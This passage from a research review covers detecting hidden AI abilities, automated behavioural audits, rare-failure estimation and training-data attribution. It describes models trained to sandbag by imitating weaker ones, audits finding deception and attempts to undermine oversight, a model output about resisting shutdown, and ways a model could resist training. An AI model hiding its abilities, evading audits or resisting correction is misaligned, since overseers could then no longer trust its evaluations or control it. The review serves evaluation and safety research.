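| Yew | Harmless copy of a weak model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time but could not train the models. It judged only Oak correctly and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model, so Cedar's mistakes looked genuine. Yew was that smaller model, with added layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it found Yew's weakness suspicious.

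Prompting badly misled the blue team, which tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception in Cedar. But harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

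In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on one correct worked example revealed that Cedar was underperforming on purpose and helped show that Maple was not, bringing the team to two correct judgments out of five. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, but later analysis found that a single example from that task would have revealed its hidden performance. Examples from other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with Oak. An evaluator therefore needs to guess which tasks a model is failing on purpose, or train it on every task that matters.

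Ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same Llama model, and password-trained models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own goals. Still, the exercise is good evidence that reading transcripts and trying prompts are not enough to detect a careful imitation.

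*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows another method from clinical psychology. A person who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-choice questions should get about 50 right, and has only about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer by guessing. Someone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so the method could miss them. It would also miss a model like Cedar that copies a weaker model's scores.

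### Searching for behaviour nobody thought to test

All these methods start with an ability that the tester already has in mind. To find abilities they haven't thought of, researchers have begun to use language models as testers. In an early example from 2022, Perez and colleagues had models write large numbers of test questions. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Perez's team found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

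Later systems repeat the process in a loop. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a "scientist" model that reads a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new one, with code or a model judge to score it. It discards the new task if it is too similar to an existing one. The model under test attempts the remaining tasks, and the results go into an archive from which the scientist draws its next sample.

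With GPT-4o as both the scientist model that proposes tasks and the model that attempts them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits in sequence: it reversed and capitalised the words of a sentence but did not change "dog" to "cat". Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though they were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. It can also miss whole kinds of task that the scientist model never proposes.

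A model-written test can be wrong, so an apparent failure may only reflect a bad question. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore requires verifiable evidence for each failure. It splits its search between exploring new areas and looking near failures it has already found, then groups the failures into recurring patterns. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) adapts Lu and colleagues' prompts so that each test must also distinguish between models of different skill.

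Other systems look for tendencies rather than skills. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains models to write prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words, such as making a particular false claim, and another model judges whether the prompts worked. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an investigator agent can find behaviours that researchers have planted in a model. The agent's tools range from unusual prompts to readings of the model's internal activity.

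Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for audits of this kind. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an auditor model talks to the model under test, playing the user and inventing documents and tools. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 measures, such as whether the tested model deceived the user.

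Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models in simulated companies also tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, occasionally even when the documents made clear that the company was doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were responding more to the story's pattern than to the harm.

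To check the judges, Anthropic had five models from three companies score the same transcripts. They often disagreed, and GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than the other judges did. The tool also still needs people to think of good scenarios, because its auditor mainly explores variations on them.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. The tool interprets a researcher's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios, runs them and scores the results. The researchers tested it on ten models with planted quirks, and it clearly distinguished nine of them from ordinary versions. The exception was the model with a self-promotion quirk, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. On 40 hand-scored transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores,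 although the researchers had partly tuned the instructions to that judge.

The result also depended on which model played the user. For one quirk, most of these models raised the average score by about 6 points out of 10, while GPT-5 raised it by only 1. A better auditor might bring out more of the behavior, so a low rate from an automated audit is also a lower bound.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor messages, because some models can tell when they are being tested. The more realistic scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary details, and some models overlooked those opportunities. Anthropic later handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, combined it with Bloom and added a way to run tests inside the software that a model uses in deployment.

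These audits work much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Unlike Cedar, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything.

### How much a clean result rules out

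In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed cases of a model sabotaging safety research. Such a result rules out more when it comes from more trials.

If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

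(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a case | Highest rate left open | Cases this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 trials, while a million uses would produce about 100. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If users ask things that the testers didn't, the true rate could exceed the limit in the table.

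Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it produces the behaviour. A query that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test set did. Let *Q* be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

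ln(−ln *Q*) = *c* − *d* ln *n*

where they estimate *c* and *d* from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose *Q* is 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in *n*, *Q* will be about 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem before it appears. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and an unusual test set can skew the forecast because it relies on only ten of the test queries.

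An automated search may find a failure faster than random trials, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't tell us how probable it is. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) find failures and estimate their probability by adjusting a copy of the model so that it fails more often. To correct for the adjustment, they weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, if the copy fails 20% of the time and each failure is a million times as likely as in the original, the original fails about once in 5 million outputs.

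For simple events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion weights because checking the estimates takes so many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the extra training by repeatedly shifting computation to partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure.

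### Can effort ever show that an ability is absent?

Critics can reasonably ask what testing is for if a failure never counts against an ability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical version of this objection. The proof assumes that an evaluator can judge only differences it can perceive. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can, as well as finer ones, can act as though it couldn't make the finer ones. If it exactly imitates a weaker model, no test based on behaviour alone can tell the two apart, however long the testing continues.

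The proof shows that models could conceal abilities in this way in principle, not that current models do. It also doesn't rule out methods that do more than observe behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and in Mahran's terms it can produce a different model with different behaviour. This fits the blind exercise, where Cedar's imitation withstood every prompt but not training on one example. Even fine-tuning may not work on a model that resists training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether a model could block reinforcement learning by avoiding the successful attempts that the training is meant to reward.

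Evaluators can reply that, to decide whether to release a model, they need to know whether a likely user could bring out an ability, and rarely need proof that it is absent. If a skilled team with better tools, more time and access to fine-tuning fails, an outsider with only a chat window will probably fail too. This argument is sound as long as the report states how much effort the team made and someone repeats the work when better tools appear. It is weaker for a model that might be deliberately hiding an ability, because such a model could use it later without the user's help.

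### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Critics also object that a model may learn the task during elicitation. The blind exercise contains some evidence for this. One worked example raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13, so the other roughly 22 points came from something else. Baobab, which had no hidden ability, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Several models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100% after one example, probably because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

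Training meant to reveal a model's skill can also teach it that skill. Testers can reduce this problem by using very few examples, scoring the model on different problems and giving a trusted model of similar ability the same training. One worked solution is unlikely to teach a model to program, so a large gain across many new programming problems suggests that the model already had most of the skill. The same gain after thousands of examples is much weaker evidence of this.

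The distinction also matters less for some decisions than for others. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a developer planning to release them needs to know what the model can do after fine-tuning, whether or not that taught it something new. If users can reach the model only through a chat window, they may never be able to use a skill that appears only after heavy fine-tuning.

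## The case for tracing outputs back to training documents

An evaluator who knew which training texts had already taught a model a skill could more easily judge whether a worked example taught the skill or only brought it out. Some researchers hold more generally that we understand a behaviour once we have found the texts behind it. They work in training data attribution, estimating how much particular training texts contributed to a model's output.

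In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, an open-data model with 7 billion weights, to complete a sentence beginning "When humans try to shut me down, I will". The model replied that it would not be silenced or stopped. The researchers' attribution method traced this reply to a legal brief on how federal contractors should prepare for a US government shutdown. If that is right, the reply probably has more to do with the word "shutdown" than with self-preservation, though a safety tester might take it as a sign that the model resists human control. Nobody checked the result by retraining the model without the brief, and most arguments about attribution are about how far to trust such results.

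### Matching text and causing an output

A text can match an output without having caused it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output. For example, an encyclopedia article may confirm a model's answer even if the model learned it from a hundred other pages.

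OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's entire training data for text that matches the model's answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, like words in a dictionary, so a search needs about 42 comparisons instead of the trillions a full scan would need.

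For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the corpus. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, then keeps the remaining passages made up of the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by their similarity to the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

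In one case, OLMo correctly solved a mathematics contest problem, and the tool found one step, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that step, but the calculation is common, and the match doesn't show how the model worked out that the problem required it. The tool's developers warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

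Matching can also miss a real source. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming variables broke a program into short matches that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer snippets. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are too short to contain much of the matched text, but this still means that matching gives little information about where the judgment itself came from.

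### Deriving the influence function

The direct way to find out whether a text affected a model is to remove it and retrain. Doing this for every document in OLMo's corpus would take 3.2 billion training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

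Let *θ* stand for the model's weights and *L*(*z*, *θ*) for its loss on a text *z*. Training on *n* texts finds the weights *θ*\* that minimise the average loss. Now give one text *z* an extra weight *ε*, so that training instead minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, *θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*)

When *ε* is 0, this is the original training. When *ε* is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the text's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the minimum, the slope in every direction is zero:

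(1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*zᵢ*, *θ*) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

The gradient ∇*L* lists the slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, shows how the best weights move as the text's weight changes:

*H* (d*θ*/d*ε*) + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*)

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around *θ*\*. Its inverse allows large movements in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only small ones where it curves steeply. Removing the text means a step of −1/*n* in *ε*, so the weights move by approximately (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*). Multiplying this movement by the slope of the loss on a query *q* gives the influence function:

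change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*, *θ*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*)

For a language model, *q* is usually a prompt paired with the answer being studied, and a higher loss means the answer is less probable. A positive result therefore means that *z* made the answer more probable, and a negative result means that *z* made it less probable.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number *θ*, and the loss on a number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)². The mean of the data minimises the average loss, so *θ*\* = 4.

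To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we need its gradient, which is *θ*\* − 10 = −6. The Hessian is the second derivative of the loss, which is 1 everywhere. The predicted movement is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which takes *θ* from 4 to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives *θ* = 2.

For the query 3, the gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, so the predicted change in loss is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is 0, because the model is 1 above the query before the removal and 1 below it afterwards, which gives a loss of ½ both times.

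Two approximations cause these errors. The formula uses the curvature of all four data points, although only three remain, so it divides −6 by 4 instead of 3. It also treats the query's loss as a straight line, but the actual loss falls to zero at *θ* = 3 and then rises. Along the straight line, the loss would go from ½ to −1, but a squared loss can't be negative.

Both errors shrink when the removed item is a small part of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, the formula gives a change of −0.0015 in the loss on the query when a single 10 is removed, which is within 0.1% of the true change. A pretraining corpus contains billions of documents, so the size of the step is rarely the main problem for language models.

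### Why the assumptions fail for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction at that point, since otherwise the Hessian may not have an inverse. Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the formula with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple model that meets the conditions, but poorly for neural networks.

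Researchers divided the disagreement between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. A network's loss has many low points, so retraining from a new random start can end in a different one for reasons unrelated to the removed text. Damping, a constant added to make the Hessian invertible, also keeps the weights close to where they were. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training. The other two parts are the straight-line approximation and the error in calculating the inverse. The first three parts caused most of the disagreement on every task the researchers tried.

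Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question. They define new weights that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new output, old output) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*\*‖² − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, *θ*)

*D* measures how far the model's output on each training text has moved from its present output, and *λ* is the damping. The last term pushes the model to do worse on *z*, while the first two keep everything else as it was. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function, and influence functions matched it closely on a wide range of tasks. Later literature has largely accepted this account. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents this version as a way to avoid the original's unrealistic assumptions.

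Estimating how a finished model would change if it were pushed to forget one text may be enough for an engineer looking for mislabelled training examples. It is less useful to an author who wants to know whether a model could have written a passage without their book. A model trained without the book might have learned the same thing from other books, and the estimate provides little evidence about that.

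Retraining a model with one text removed is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on chance in training and can miss the combined effect of several texts. If two documents state the same fact, the model may lose it only when both are removed.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10^18 entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 2 million terabytes, which is too much for anyone to store, let alone invert. The method that needs the least computation leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the query and the training text directly. Other methods keep some of its information about curvature.

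K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, ignores interactions between layers and simplifies the curvature within each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates these from two tables of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The approximation assumes the two are statistically independent, which is only roughly true. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the amount of curvature in each direction. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked texts almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

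TrackStar compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It estimates curvature from the compressed gradients and gives less weight to directions that dominate queries in general. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because a few texts with very large gradients would otherwise rank at the top for every query. Researchers can compress a corpus once and reuse the result for any number of queries.

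Trajectory methods follow the training run itself, so they don't have to assume that training reached a minimum. If the model used text *z* at step *s* of a run of *T* steps, its influence on a query is approximately

*ηₛ* ∇*L*(*q*, *θ_T*)ᵀ (*I* − *η_{T−1}H_{T−1}*) ⋯ (*I* − *η_{s+1}H_{s+1}*) ∇*L*(*z*, *θₛ*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *I* is the identity matrix. Training on the text at step *s* shifts the weights, and each bracket describes how one later step changes what remains of that shift. For a single weight with *ηH* = 0.01 at every step, 37% of the shift remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. An older method, TracIn, omits the brackets and adds up the similarity of the gradients at several points in training.

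These formulas describe plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW, an optimiser that also uses earlier gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and checked it by replaying training runs with one text left out of the step that used it. For GPT-2, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. For a version of Llama with about a billion weights, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Errors grew with the number of training steps remaining after the model used the text, which makes it harder to trace anything learned early in pretraining.

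*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library for these methods. The AdamW version reached a correlation of 0.85 on GPT-2, but that run lasted only 16 steps, with 512 short sequences in batches of 32. The library can process models with 110 billion weights, though the experiments at that size measured speed and memory, not accuracy.

### Validation by retraining on random subsets

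Removing one text from a large corpus usually has too small an effect to measure, so researchers often test attribution scores on groups of texts. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record its loss on a query. They then add up the attribution scores of the texts in each subset to predict how the losses will rank. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, averaged over queries.

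Suppose texts A, B and C have scores of 5, 2 and 1 for some query. The subset AB then totals 7, AC totals 6 and BC totals 3. If the model trained on AB does best on the query and the one trained on BC does worst, the score is 1, and if the order is reversed, the score is −1.

Dagli and colleagues used this test on pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, with 256 subsets and 500 queries. Their method, STRIDE, learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity that imitate the effect of training on each subset. It then estimates which individual texts best explain those effects, assuming that only a few matter for any query. Across all methods and sizes, the scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, and STRIDE had the highest at every size. On the 537-million-weight models, STRIDE scored 0.18, a gradient method called LoGRA scored 0.13, and a general-purpose measure of similarity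 in meaning, which doesn't use the trained model, scored 0.11.

These scores are low. With a correlation of 0.18, the method would put two randomly chosen subsets in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the shortfall may come from chance in training, because two models trained on the same subset also differ, and some may come from adding up the scores of individual texts, which ignores redundancy and other interactions between them. The best methods scored only somewhat better on three fine-tuning datasets, at 0.16 to 0.24. Researchers can still learn something from an average over thousands of texts, but a single ranking of pretraining documents is weak evidence about the document at the top.

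### Facts, reasoning and word search

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC. The researchers read the highest-ranked texts and looked for patterns. As Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the main observation, influence followed surface features more than meaning, although the patterns became more abstract in larger models. The work showed that the calculation was possible at that scale, but reading the top texts could not establish whether they had produced the behaviour.

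In 2025, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. They found that the same documents often influenced a model's answers to many reasoning questions of one type, apparently because the documents demonstrated the procedure. The answers to those questions rarely appeared in the most influential documents. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. This is some of the best evidence that models learn general methods from text as well as memorising answers. The results for facts were less clear, since Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

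Ordinary word search is better at finding such documents. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar in 2025, found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. Akyürek and colleagues reported a similar result for TracIn in 2022.

This may not mean influence functions failed. Matlin and colleagues note that influential texts can support an answer without stating the fact, for instance by making a name or type of relation more familiar. If a model says that someone was born in Paris partly because Paris is a common birthplace, texts about other people born there contributed to the answer. Influence functions could still be better than BM25 at finding the texts that caused an answer, even if BM25 would be better at finding a text to cite for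 it.

But some of the gap comes from how researchers calculate the scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew every possible source. TRAK, a method that compresses gradients, recovered about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions made both methods worse. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the invented names.

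Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in a document carried the evidence, and averaging over the whole document diluted it. The usual loss made this worse because its gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A token the model predicts with 99% confidence counts one-fiftieth as much as one it predicts with 50% confidence, even though the confident prediction may be the fact the model has just learned. Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

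They also tested the correction by retraining, using a benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023) of facts that a model can state only after fine-tuning on a known set of abstracts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 8% under the original scoring and by 40% after the correction to the loss. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. These results are much more encouraging than the pretraining scores, but the models had learned the facts recently, and each benchmark answer in the invented-fact test was a single token. Facts that appear thousands of times during pretraining are harder to trace.

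### A controlled test in pretraining

In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining in cases where the sources of a model's behavior are at least approximately known. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on all the sentences and another on only the sentences without that property. If the first model handled the property correctly on a test item and the second did not, the removed sentences were probably responsible for the first model's success. For those items, the researchers checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

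The models used GPT-2's design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in the property being tested, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The factual tests used a benchmark of relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and a model had to rank the right answer first under three different phrasings. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the right version minus their influence on the wrong one. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and simple gradient similarity by precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property.

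The table gives results for the largest grammar models and the two models used for facts, one trained on public-domain and freely licensed text and the other on Wikipedia.

| Property | Example | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% |
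| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, public text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

On average, the influence functions favoured sentences with the property in most settings, but individual rankings were much less consistent. The best result, 86%, also comes from few test items. The filtered model still got 91.3% of the 1,000 "there" pairs right, so at most 87 pairs could count as learned from the removed sentences.

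BM25 had perfect precision on reflexive pronouns, where the sentences share an obvious word, and matched the best influence method on word order in questions. It did worse on everything else, including facts. The subtraction puts BM25 at a disadvantage, which helps explain the apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the words "France" and "Germany" to search for. Ranking sentences by the correct version alone improved BM25 substantially. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while simple gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

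Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. A model might learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", which links the boy to a masculine pronoun without using a reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute the fragments partly to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

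The figures for facts may understate how well the method works. A sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, but for less common names the researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned just one, so some sentences that helped the full model learn a fact could count as misses. On the other hand, filtering barely changed accuracy on facts. For the Wikipedia model, the full version got only 261 facts right that the filtered version got wrong, and chance differences between the two training runs might explain some of these cases. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure the size of such differences.

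Outside an experiment, people often have no matched wrong answer whose score they can subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for facts, questions and "there", but not for reflexives or words that need a negative. The models were also very small by current standards. The study is good evidence both that influence functions detect something relevant in pretraining data and that a tester shouldn't treat the top ten texts as a list of sources.

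### Acting on the rankings

If attribution finds the texts behind a harmful behaviour, removing those texts should weaken the behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 test of this by Coalson and colleagues, who trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank documents by their influence on toxic outputs. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction and 13% worse on a reading test.

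The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages, common words that appear in both toxic and harmless text, and odd tokens in otherwise harmless documents. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic outputs and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. These clusters made up about 2% of all tokens, and penalising them during training made toxicity 4 to 10 times lower in models of up to a billion weights, while the text stayed about as fluent. As in the experiments with invented facts, the signal was in small parts of documents, so whole-document scores hid it.

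Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast in fine-tuning. They studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour and changed 2.5% of the data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help.

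Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals, and less often when the new responses gave answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. The ranking was evidently a good guide to which examples to rewrite to change the model's behaviour, but influence functions predict the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed. A developer could therefore use the rankings to edit data, but could not infer from them that the original examples had caused the behaviour.

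### What evidence each claim needs

In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues distinguished five claims about training data and argued that people often use evidence for one to support another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These texts contributed to the behaviour | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the texts would be useful in later training |
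| A certain property explains their contribution | A reading of the texts that also considers rival explanations, such as shared wording | Whether the model really depended on that property |
| The pattern holds in new cases | Successful predictions on evidence that played no part in finding the pattern | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data changes the behaviour | A comparison that isolates the change and measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
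| The data shaped the model's internal computation in a certain way | A separately tested account of how data, internal activity and behaviour are connected | Which data to use next |

For the claim in the first row, researchers have to specify the change they mean, because removing a text, giving it slightly less weight and replacing it with another text can have different effects. For the shutdown reply at the start of this section, there is evidence only for this first claim. The idea that the model was responding to the word "shutdown" is a claim of the second kind, and testing it would require at least a comparison with other texts that use the word in other senses. Coalson and colleagues provided evidence for the fourth claim, but they reused the same token selections on the same corpus, so their result doesn't show that the method would work on new text.

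Matlin and colleagues think attribution would be most valuable if it identified properties of good training data that developers could look for in any corpus. A ranking of documents applies only to the model and corpus that produced it, but such properties could help developers choose data for the next model. They propose testing this on text that was not used to find the properties, with a comparison against methods of choosing data that need less computation, such as a simple classifier. Each method would get the same total amount of computation, including any used for attribution. They have not run this comparison, but they accept that their position fails if the other methods do as well.

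## The case for retraining models on altered data

Researchers can test whether certain documents gave a model an ability by training another model without them and checking whether the ability is missing. Advocates of this method, called counterfactual retraining, prefer it to most attribution scores because those scores estimate what retraining would show, often poorly. Retraining gives direct evidence, but each answer takes at least one extra training run and applies only to the change the researchers made.

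### How to set up a fair comparison

The two models should have the same architecture, training settings and amount of text, and differ only in what the text contains. Researchers can then estimate the effect of some texts on a test score:

effect = average score with the texts − average score without them

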